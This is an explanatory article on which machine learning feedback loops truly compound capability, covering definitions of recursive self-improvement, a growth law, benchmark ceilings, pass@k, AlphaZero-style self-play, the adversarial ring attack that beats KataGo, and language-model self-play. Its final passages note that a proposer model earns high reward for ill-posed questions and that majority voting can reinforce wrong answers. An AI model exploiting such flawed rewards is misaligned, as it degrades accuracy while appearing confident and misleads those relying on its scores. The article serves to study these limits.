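# Which machine learning feedback loops compound capability and which only look recursive

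## What a feedback loop must do to compound

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running the model on examples or tasks, measuring how far each output is from the target, and adjusting the weights to bring later outputs closer. A language model, the type used in chatbots and coding assistants, first learns to predict the next piece of a text. Later training shapes it to answer questions, write software or solve problems.

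In the simplest arrangement people supply the examples, the targets and the training procedure. A feedback loop takes some of this from a machine's own earlier output. Six kinds of loop do so in different ways:

- In self-play, a system plays a game against copies of itself and trains on the results.
- In adversarial training, an attacker searches for inputs on which a model fails, and the model trains on those inputs.
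- In distillation, a model called the student trains to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can then teach the next model.
- In training on synthetic data, a model trains on text or solutions that it or an earlier model wrote.
- In AutoML, short for automated machine learning, a program searches for better model designs and training settings.
- Language models can also write the code that trains or runs their successors.

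A turn is one full pass around a feedback loop, from a system's output to the improved system that the output helps produce. A loop compounds when each turn's gain makes the next turn more productive, so that the percentage gain per turn holds steady or rises while all outside inputs stay fixed. It saturates when the gains per turn shrink toward zero.

### Three claims behind one word

The word "recursive" conflates three claims that need very different amounts of evidence: that a system's output becomes its input, that the loop adds new ability, and that each cycle makes the next one more productive.

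Feeding output back into the process that produced it is easy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) observes that arguably most technologies have feedback effects of this sort, and that AI has had them for a long time. Finding such a loop in a laboratory's workflow is therefore only weak evidence that capability is compounding.

New ability is harder to show, because a loop can raise a model's scores without widening what the model can do. Suppose a language model solves a problem once in fifty attempts, and a filter keeps the successful attempts for training. The next model may solve the problem nine times in ten. This is called amplification, because the loop makes a model do more often what it could already do occasionally. Amplification can be very useful in practice, but further rounds of training can only raise the success rate on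 that problem from 90% to 100%.

A loop can also add a lot of real ability without making its turns more productive. A Go program that trains by self-play finds moves that nobody taught it, and as it improves, it gives itself stronger opposition for the next turn. But skill at Go does not help the program design a better learning algorithm. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the systems that passed human level at Go and chess used learning algorithms that people designed and that stayed fixed throughout.

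Whether a loop compounds is a separate question from whether people take part in it. Turing Post, a newsletter on AI, ranks three claims by strength. The weakest is that a model contributes to AI development, for example by writing a useful training script. A stronger claim is that the contribution makes the next round more effective, and the strongest is that the process can continue without people directing it. But a fully automatic loop might gain nothing after its third round, while one that involves many people might still compound.

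### What authors mean by recursive self-improvement

The strong version is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI), a term with no settled meaning. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) starts with the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines and so set off an intelligence explosion. The collection also includes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 use of the term "recursive self-improvement", which he applied to a "seed AI", a system built to understand and modify itself.

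Definitions of recursive self-improvement (RSI) vary widely. Willison (2026) applies the term to any case of AI systems helping to train their successors. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says no such system exists yet. The essay also reports that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, so Anthropic already has RSI by Willison's definition but not by its own. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the essay, elsewhere distinguishes "maximalist" RSI, in which a system builds its successor autonomously, from "prosaic" RSI, a compounding speedup in AI labs' productivity.

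Lermen's definition in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* is stricter than any of these. It requires a system to modify itself directly and understand what it is modifying, as when a model sees that its working memory is too small and enlarges it. An automated researcher that trains successors whose workings it cannot see would not qualify. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the researcher Nathan Lambert defines RSI by its dynamics instead. Models must keep producing further models, each new model must bring bigger improvements than the one before, and friction must not cancel out the gains. Lambert expects friction to keep progress closer to a straight line than to an exponential.

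OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the terms "progress toward RSI" and "full RSI" without defining either. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that everyone agrees RSI involves feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models, but that they disagree on how strong or autonomous this feedback must be. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues stopped using RSI as a technical term and ask instead about "self-sustaining acceleration", which occurs when AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without growth in human labour, training compute or any other outside input. This is close to asking whether a loop compounds, and it could be measured.

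### Four questions to ask of any loop

Since the labels are so unreliable, it is safer to take each loop apart with the same questions:

1. What returns as input?
2. What must still come from outside?
3. Does the gain per turn shrink, hold or grow?
4. Is the ability that improves the one that drives the loop?

A loop may feed back a game record, an input that caused a failure, a teacher's answers, a network design or a piece of code. It also matters where the improvement ends up, because the next turn of the loop can't build on an improvement that has been lost. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, that when a model only revises its answer, the improvement is lost at the end of the session, while changes to the surrounding software can accumulate indefinitely.

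Outside inputs are easy to overlook because many authors call a process self-improving even when it depends on them. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires that the process run without continuous human supervision and that each round build on earlier ones, but it explicitly allows teacher models and automated evaluators. A student model that learns from a much stronger teacher can meet this definition, though it may stop improving once it matches the teacher. In a strictly closed loop, every round runs on the system's own output, with no new human data, no outside teacher and no growth in other inputs. Chen and colleagues use "closed loop" to mean the absence of human review, so a process could be closed in their sense even if its computing budget doubled every year.

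The most common outside input is a verifier, meaning anything that decides whether an output is correct, such as the rules of a game, a test suite, a proof checker or another model. Chen and colleagues use "verifier" only for checkers that are guaranteed to be sound, and call the rest judges. The broader sense is more useful for comparing loops, because a loop runs on whatever signal it has, sound or not. They find that researchers have demonstrated stronger self-improvement where the check is stronger, and this holds under either definition.

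An example from Zhang and colleagues shows why it matters which ability drives the loop. A coding agent, which is a language model that edits and runs software, rewrites its own code. Getting better at coding may also make it better at rewriting itself, because that is a coding task. If the agent is scored on poetry instead, its poems may improve every turn without making it any better at editing its code. Zhang and colleagues try to remove this dependence by letting the agent edit its own procedure for making improvements. Some of what it learned in one domain helped in another, but they say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

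Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into that search, so a loop could accelerate progress in algorithm design while most other abilities lag behind. Lambert worries about the opposite, that models will improve at many tasks without getting correspondingly better at building models.

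### The growth law

Whether the gain per turn shrinks, holds or grows has a simple mathematical form. Let A stand for the ability that drives the loop, and suppose that its rate of improvement depends only on its present level:

dA/dt = A^p

Here t is time, or roughly the number of turns, and the exponent p measures how strongly ability feeds back into improvement. Economists call p an elasticity, meaning that one percent more ability raises the speed of improvement by about p percent. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, A^(p − 1). As A rises, this rate falls if p is below 1, stays constant if p equals 1, and rises if p is above 1.

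The equation has an exact solution. Starting from A = 1, it is A = e^t when p = 1, and otherwise

A = [1 + (1 − p)t]^(1/(1 − p))

| Exponent p | A at t = 1 | A at t = 1.5 | A at t = 1.9 | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.06 | 3.80 | grows without limit, but ever more slowly in proportion |
| 1 | 2.72 | 4.48 | 6.69 | grows at a constant proportional rate |
| 1.5 | 4 | 16 | 400 | becomes infinite at t = 2 |

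At t = 1 the three cases are still within a factor of two of each other, so someone measuring a loop early could easily miss the difference, even though one case is heading for infinity and another will grow only slowly.

Cunningham and colleagues describe growth with an exponent below 1 as "fizzling out", an exponent of exactly 1 as a knife-edge, and growth with an exponent above 1 as self-sustaining acceleration. They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, which happens under this law for any constant exponent above 1. Since no real quantity becomes infinite, the law must stop holding before t = 2 because the loop runs out of chips, electricity, data or undiscovered improvements.

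The term "fizzling out" can mislead. With p = 0.5, ability is 1, 2.25, 4, 6.25 and 9 at successive whole values of t, so each gain is larger than the one before. But the proportional growth rate falls, from 100% per unit of time at the start to 67% at t = 1 and 50% at t = 2. Such a loop neither compounds nor saturates. The gains shrink only if p is negative. With p = −1, ability is 1, 1.73, 2.24 and 2.65 at the first four of those times, and it still grows without limit.

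The philosopher David Chalmers (2010, reproduced in Cunningham's collection of definitions) stated a "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the pace of improvement depended only on design capacity, the thesis would imply that p is 1. But improvements may get harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones. Doubling design capacity would then less than double the pace, and p would be below 1 even if the thesis is true. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that p is well below 1 in established industries, from agriculture to semiconductors.

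Growing outside inputs can completely hide this slowdown. If research effort L multiplies the right-hand side, the equation becomes dA/dt = L × A^0.5, and the proportional growth rate of A is L/A^0.5. When L grows by 10% a year, this rate settles where A^0.5 also grows by 10% a year, which means A grows by about 20% a year. An observer would see steady exponential growth for as long as the hiring continued. If L stopped growing, the growth rate of A would start to fall at once.

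Real data have this ambiguity. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They also cite estimates that staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year for part of that time, and that the stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. The factor of 700 alone is therefore not enough to determine how much of the progress resulted from earlier progress.

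The value of p can also change over time. Some components of a training system have little room to improve. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, if the low-level routines that run on the chips are already 50% efficient, they can improve by at most a factor of two. Progress might spurt while AI improves such components, then stall on the parts AI cannot help with. With many linked variables, the exponent becomes a sum of products of elasticities, but the threshold is still 1.

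### Why every score with a maximum flattens

The growth law describes ability, but researchers mostly observe test scores. A score with a maximum must eventually level off, even if the ability it measures keeps growing.

If a system's quality never falls and has a fixed maximum, its gains must shrink toward zero over an endless run. A system that scores 60% on a test, for example, can gain at most 40 more percentage points in total, so it can gain ten points at most four times and one point at most forty times. For any amount, however small, only a finite number of turns can gain at least that much. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) prove this in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* for coding agents that keep revising their own work, with a companion result about models whose weights stay frozen. They call the mathematics elementary, and it is, but the result depends on its assumptions,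 above all that quality has a fixed maximum, which is impossible for a loop that gains at least some fixed amount every turn.

Elo ratings illustrate this effect. The Elo system, which comes from chess, rates players from their game results so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other. If a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains exactly 100 Elo points each turn of the loop, its expected win rate, ignoring draws, goes from 50% to 64%, then 76%, 85%, 91%, 95% and 97%. Its progress appears to slow on a chart of win rate, even though its rating rises in a straight line.

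So a flattening benchmark score does not by itself show that the underlying ability is flattening. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest that the test has been seen to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation. Saturation mostly reflects the limits of the benchmark, so stagnation is the better reason to doubt that a loop is compounding.

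Even a decline in something with no obvious maximum can have an ordinary explanation. Across 401 AI-assisted programming sessions, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found that the amount of code changed fell steadily from one saved revision to the next. They found the same pattern in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools existed, and they leave the cause open.

Measures without a fixed maximum avoid the addition problem. One is the length of task a model can complete, expressed as the time a person would need. According to Anthropic, its models went from tasks of about four minutes in March 2024 to tasks of twelve hours two years later. Scores on SWE-bench, a test built from real software bugs, also rose from low single digits to nearly 100% in two years, which left little room to show further progress. But an open-ended measure still needs tasks that are hard enough. METR estimated that the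 later Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR's existing tasks could measure.

An Elo rating depends on the opponents, and in a game with a perfect strategy it stops rising once a program plays that strategy. The scale is also logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying the odds of winning by ten, so a steady gain in rating per turn is exponential growth in the odds. The same loop therefore has an exponent of 0 when measured in rating and 1 when measured in odds. Since whether growth is exponential depends on the units, the natural unit for judging compounding is one tied to what the loop does, such as how much less computing the next turn needs for the same result.

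### Measuring reach

Test scores have another weakness, which matters most for language models: an average success rate mixes up what a model can do with how often it does it. Researchers separate the two by letting the model try many times. Pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. For a single problem, let p now stand for the probability that one attempt succeeds (it has nothing to do with the exponent in the growth law). All k independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

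pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the figure for a whole test is the average of this over its problems. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1%, a pass@10 of about 10%, a pass@100 of 63% and a pass@256 of 92%. If p is zero, no number of attempts helps.

Reach is the set of problems that a model solves at least once when allowed very many attempts. Pass@k reflects reach when k is large, because rare successes then count almost as much as reliable ones. In a hypothetical test of two problems, a model solves the easier one half the time and the harder one 2% of the time before a training loop runs. Afterwards it solves the easier one 95% of the time and the harder one never. Its pass@1 has risen from 26% to 47.5%, but its pass@256 has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), a study of models trained on automatically checked answers,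 therefore reports the whole curve from one attempt to 256. If pass@1 rises and pass@256 stays the same, the loop has amplified existing ability. New ability should also raise pass@k at large k.

Putting a measured success rate into the formula gives answers that are too low, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed. For example, a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts will usually fail all of the first ten, and the formula then predicts that it will never succeed. The paper supplied the estimator that later work adopted. It takes n attempts, counts the c correct ones, and computes the chance that k attempts picked from the n without replacement include at least one correct one.

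Reach only means something relative to a stated budget of attempts, because there is no value of k at which it is complete. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that when a test contains enough very hard problems, the unsolved share falls as a power of k. If that power is one half, for instance, each halving of the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts. Letting k go to infinity doesn't solve this. As *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out, the measure then becomes the fraction of problems with a nonzero chance of success, and a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any text.

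The other difficulty is that a model can pass by luck. Suppose a contest question has a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer, and the verifier checks only that number. A model that guesses blindly will pass at least once about 23% of the time in 256 attempts and 63% of the time in 1,000. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 attempts for this reason, but this misses abilities that show up less often. A stricter verifier eases the trade-off. Blind guessing will almost never satisfy a proof checker that examines every step, so a rare success is much better evidence that the model could solve the problem.

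## Self-play in board games

AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind, 2017) learned to play the board game Go without using any human games. An earlier version, AlphaGo Lee, learned partly from human games and in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and played only against itself, so it is very nearly a closed loop in the strict sense and a good test of what a system can gain from its own output.

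### One turn of AlphaGo Zero

The program has one neural network. Given a board position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, build a turn of the loop from four steps:

1. Search. Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulations, each following one line of play into the future. At every position along the line it picks the move with the best combination of past results and a bonus, which is larger for moves the network rates highly and smaller for moves it has already tried often. On reaching a new position, it asks the network for an evaluation and updates the averages along the line.
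2. Play. The number of visits to each move gives a new set of move probabilities, and the program draws its move from these. It plays both sides this way until the game ends.
3. Score. The rules of Go determine the winner.
4. Train. The program adjusts the weights so that the network's move probabilities come closer to the search's, and its estimates come closer to the actual results. The new weights guide the search in the next games.

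In symbols, let **p** be the network's move probabilities, v its estimate, **π** the search's move probabilities and z the result of the game. Training minimises

(z − v)² − **π** · log **p**

plus a small penalty on large weights.

Suppose the network gives a probability of 60% to an obvious capture and 5% to a quiet move elsewhere. The simulations follow the capture a few moves deep and keep reaching positions that the network evaluates as lost, so the search shifts to the quiet move, which ends up with 1,200 of the 1,600 visits. The search therefore gives the quiet move a probability of 75%, and training moves the network's 5% toward 75%. The next search of a similar position starts from a better guess and can use its simulations to look further ahead.

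Search is the step that adds strength. Without it, **π** would equal **p**, and training would pull the network's move probabilities toward their existing values. After a longer training run, the network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, while the same network with five seconds of search per move reached 5,185. Taken literally, that 2,130-point gap means odds of about 200,000 to 1 in favor of the version with search.

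The search uses the rules of the game to compute exactly which position follows each move. The rules also provide an exact verifier that takes almost no compute to run and works equally well for games between beginners and games between superhuman players. A loop that trains on text has no such verifier for most of the text it generates, which makes self-play with language models harder.

Researchers call this pattern of search followed by imitation expert iteration: the slow search is the expert, and the fast network is its apprentice. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, calls it an "amplification process", meaning that search turns a network into a stronger player. (Iterated distillation and amplification, a form of repeated distillation, uses the word in the same way.)

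AlphaGo Zero did much more than amplify, in the previous section's narrower sense of the word. Suppose a random player picks an acceptable move one time in ten. Its chance of getting through 100 moves against a professional is then 10^−100, so a filter that kept only its wins against professionals would in practice keep nothing. Self-play avoids this problem because the opponent is exactly as weak as the learner. Every decisive game has a winner, so the system can learn from the first game onward.

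### How strong the programs became

AlphaGo Zero's first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. The program surpassed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and beat it 100 games to 0 after 72 hours. Silver and colleagues report smooth progress, without the oscillations and forgetting that earlier work on self-play had suggested.

A network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, but trained on human games, was better at predicting professionals' moves. The self-taught AlphaGo Zero still beat it within the first 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences and later favored previously unknown variations. Oddly, it was late to learn ladders, a capturing sequence that human beginners learn almost at once.

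A second run of AlphaGo Zero used a larger network and lasted 40 days. The resulting program played AlphaGo Master, the strongest existing program, which used human data and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. Based on their Elo ratings, AlphaGo Zero was expected to win about 87 games in 100, and it won 89. Elo ratings therefore predicted results well among programs of this kind.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied nearly the same loop to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Their program, AlphaZero, trained for 700,000 steps on each game and then played matches of 100 games:

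| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo, the 2017 computer champion | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero passed Stockfish at chess after four hours of training and Elmo at shogi after less than two. The AlphaZero paper gives eight hours for passing AlphaGo Lee at Go, but DeepMind (2018) later gave 30. In chess, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, so its advantage came from how it chose which positions to examine.

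Progress also appears to have slowed in the chess run. AlphaZero went from random play to Stockfish's level in its first 300,000 training steps. After 400,000 more, it scored 64% against Stockfish, a lead of only about 100 Elo points. Some of this slowdown comes from chess itself, because strong players draw so often that rating differences shrink.

### What more compute buys

Progress is easier to measure in smaller games, because researchers can compare a program with perfect play. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Between random and perfect play, the best rating rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training compute. This rate was the same on every board size, and ratings stopped rising at perfect play. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied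 the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) found the same pattern in Connect Four and Pentago, another line-making game. In Connect Four, ratings kept rising with the logarithm of network size until the programs were within ten Elo points of a perfect solver, so the self-play loop kept producing gains until there was almost no room left to improve.

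Because Elo rises with the logarithm of compute, each equal gain takes more compute than the last. In Hex, if every turn of the self-play loop uses the same amount of compute, going from 10 turns to 11 adds about 21 Elo points, and going from 100 to 101 adds about 2. If anything, these figures overstate the loop's gains, because Jones's curves use the best network size at each level of compute, and a network of fixed size would level off sooner.

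This result might still depend on measuring strength in ratings rather than odds. Neumann and Gros do the conversion. They define playing strength γ so that one player's odds against another are the ratio of their strengths, and find

γ ∝ C^α

where C is training compute. The exponent α is 0.55 for both of their games, and they calculate roughly 1.3 for Jones's Hex results. On fixed hardware C grows in proportion to time t, so, leaving out constants, γ = t^α. Differentiating and writing the result in terms of γ gives

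dγ/dt = α γ^(1 − 1/α)

This is the growth law from the previous section with an exponent of 1 − 1/α, or about 0.2 for Hex and −0.8 for the other two games. Because the exponent is below 1 for every positive α, a loop whose strength follows a power law in compute does not compound, even when strength is measured in odds.

Jones offers a toy model in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute wins two-thirds of the time, which is close to the result in Hex. Jones says the similarity may be a coincidence. If it isn't, self-play resembles a long search through a pool of strategies, in which finding a good one doesn't speed up the search for the next.

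### What the convergence proofs leave out

All these ratings come from games against similar programs or a few fixed opponents. There are proofs that idealized versions of self-play eventually produce a player that nobody can beat.

The convergence guarantees for self-play concern two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on by changing strategy alone, and in a zero-sum game a player who follows one cannot be exploited. In fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951, each player repeatedly finds the best reply to the mixture of everything the opponent has played so far. Wang, Gleave and colleagues note in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that idealized self-play of this kind provably converges to an equilibrium.

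Rock-paper-scissors shows why the whole history matters. If a program trains only against its latest version, and that version always plays rock, the next version will learn to always play paper, the one after that scissors, and the third rock again. Each version beats the previous one in every game, so a chart of those wins would show perfect progress even though the program is back where it started. Jones points out that Elo ratings are entirely uninformative in such a game.

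If the program instead plays the best reply to all its past throws, it still cycles, but each throw stays the best reply for longer and longer. After one rock and one paper, the best reply is paper again, and scissors does not become the only best reply until the history contains one rock and three papers. The overall proportions of rock, paper and scissors approach one third each, a mix that no opponent can beat on average.

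The convergence guarantee applies to the average of all past strategies, but a laboratory normally releases the latest network, and AlphaZero generated its games with the latest weights. The proofs also assume exact best replies or errors that shrink to zero, and training a neural network on a sample of games guarantees neither. Convergence in the limit may also be of little practical use in Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions.

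AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, dealt with cycling by keeping a league of opponents. The league held frozen copies of past agents, and the main agents played more often against the opponents that beat them. It also included exploiters, which were agents trained to find weaknesses in the others. An agent that forgets how to beat an old strategy will lose to the frozen copies that use it. However, a league takes much more computation than simple self-play and covers only the strategies its agents have found.

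There was also an argument that Go didn't need a league. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that real games become more transitive as skill rises, so if A beats B and B beats C, A will usually beat C. Strong players would then fall into something close to a single ranking, and cycles would be a problem only for beginners.

### The holes in KataGo

Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, using only the adversary's own moves as training data. During its search, the adversary queried KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. The adversary started with random weights and played weaker versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones with more search.

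The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. A hard-coded rule about when to pass stopped the attack completely.

The researchers then attacked the patched program and found a weakness that was much harder to fix. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. Training this adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 97% of games against the unpatched program at 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. With ten million simulations per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

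The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. The wins form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the adversary's strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The researcher won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

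In December 2022 KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with this kind of ring. The new networks learned to beat the original adversary, but after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it started winning again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later KataGo networks and tried two more defences. In one, KataGo and the adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Their project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, gives a further result for the December 2023 network.

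| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Win rate of an adversary trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with ring positions in training, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| The same, with more positions added, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer player | 65,536 | 78% |

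All the attacks in the table use rings, which differ in size and shape in ways that hardly matter to a human player. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had encountered, but not rings in general. The defences made attacks harder. After the arms race, a newly trained adversary won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 simulations per move, but only 4% when it used 4,096.

Changing the network design did not remove the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays opponents that choose moves the way it does may rarely reach a position that exposes an error they share. The verifier always identifies the winner correctly, but it doesn't solve this problem because it only scores games that are played. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a population of opponents, but have not shown that this would work.

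Since those tests, KataGo's self-play has begun switching to transformers, according to an August 2026 announcement on its project page. The project's updates through September mention no tests against ring attacks. The new networks are stronger, but the earlier transformer's 78% loss rate is a reason to doubt that the new design has solved the problem. According to the page, KataGo's ratings may also be slightly inflated because its networks play only each other, and the rating games use a variety of networks "to avoid rock-paper-scissors".

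### Still far above human

The ring attack does not show that KataGo is weak in general. Professionals and amateurs had used the program for years before Wang and colleagues found the attack, and the researchers know of no one who had exploited it earlier. Finding it took thousands of GPU-days of training aimed specifically at KataGo.

A match in July 2026 better shows KataGo's ordinary strength. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1, but had two free stones in each game, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. KataGo had dominated earlier games against professionals with the same handicap. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a newspaper report on the second game, puts the value of the two stones at about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's thinking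 time. Shin won by avoiding complicated fights and protecting his initial lead.

The best human needed a large head start and far more time. The ring attack shows that a rating earned against similar players is a poor measure of worst-case performance, but self-play clearly produced a great deal of real skill.

### The four questions

The loop feeds back records of self-play games, in which each position is labeled with the search's move probabilities and the game's final result. The improvement stays in the weights, so the next round starts from the improved network.

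Self-play needs no human games, but the rules, the computing power and the learning method still come from outside the loop. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games through search and self-play, and 64 to train the networks. Network design also matters. When Silver and colleagues trained different networks on the same AlphaGo Zero games, one design change improved play by over 600 Elo points and another by about 600 more.

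Each round of self-play yields a smaller gain than the last. In the games that researchers have measured closely, each further gain in rating takes a constant multiple of the previous compute, until play is perfect and can't improve. Nobody knows how far today's Go programs are from perfect play, so they may still have plenty of room to improve, though each gain would take more compute than the last.

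In self-play, the skill that improves drives only part of the loop. A better player produces better training games, but it can't redesign the network or the training procedure. Its skill also doesn't carry over to other games, so DeepMind had to train a separate copy of AlphaZero for each one. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, calls AlphaZero the first program to be both general and strong, but the general part is the algorithm, which people wrote. KataGo's designers made self-play training several orders of magnitude more efficient than it was in ELF OpenGo, an earlier open program, and in 2026 other contributors supplied a new optimizer and stronger networks. After 106 million games of self-play, KataGo still depends on people for such improvements.

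## Self-play with language models

In Go, the rules determine who wins, and each player's moves create the problems the other must solve. Self-play with a language model needs another way to set problems and check answers. In most designs, one copy of the model writes problems and another solves them. Papers call the first copy a proposer, questioner, challenger or conjecturer.

### One turn of Absolute Zero

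Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed human-written problems from this kind of training. Their system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, uses a single language model as proposer and solver, and every problem is a small piece of Python code. A turn has four steps:

1. Propose. The model sees a few of its own earlier tasks and writes a different one, consisting of a program and an input.
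2. Check. A Python interpreter runs the program and records the output. The system discards programs that crash, call restricted packages or give different outputs on two runs.
3. Solve. The model sees part of the task and must supply the rest. The interpreter checks its answer.
4. Train. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, updates the model in both roles.

Suppose the proposer writes a program that sorts a list and drops every second item, and supplies the input [4, 1, 3, 2]. The interpreter returns [1, 3]. In one type of task, the solver must predict this output. In another, it must find an input that produces the output, so [3, 2, 1] is also correct. In a third, the solver sees several inputs with their outputs and must write the program, which the system tests on examples the solver has not seen.

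The solver earns a reward for each correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

reward = 1 − s if s is strictly between 0 and 1, and 0 otherwise

The formula gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks that the solver can still solve, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, a task solved once gets a reward of 0.875 and a task solved four times gets 0.5. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) tested a reward that peaks at a 50% success rate instead, and final validation accuracy fell by 2%.

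The loop started from one example program, which returns its input unchanged. Zhao and colleagues ran it on the seven-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open programming model from Alibaba. The model's average score on three coding tests rose from 56.6% to 61.6%. On six mathematics tests it rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although the model had practised only on code. Overall scores rose more for larger models, by 5.7 points with three billion weights, 10.2 with seven billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model levelled off while the other two were still improving after 200 training steps.

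"Zero data" here means no training problems. Qwen2.5-Coder had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code. A network with random weights, like the one AlphaGo Zero started with, would almost never write a program that runs.

### When a vote replaces the interpreter

R-Zero, another 2025 system, extends the loop to mathematics problems in ordinary language, where there is no program to run. The proposer and solver start as copies of the same model and train alternately. The solver answers each question several times, and the most common answer becomes the official one. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, set out the rewards. If s is now the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the proposer earns

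min(s, 1 − s)

minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. The solver then trains on questions with middling agreement and earns a reward for matching the majority.

A code interpreter gives the right answer even when the solver fails seven times in eight, whereas a vote among the solver's answers can only return the most common one. If the solver gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time, training rewards the wrong answer. The next vote will be more lopsided and so look more confident, even though accuracy has fallen.

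Removing the interpreter also makes bad questions harder to recognise. A question with a missing condition can lead the solver to give conflicting answers, just as a difficult one does, so the proposer earns a high reward for it.

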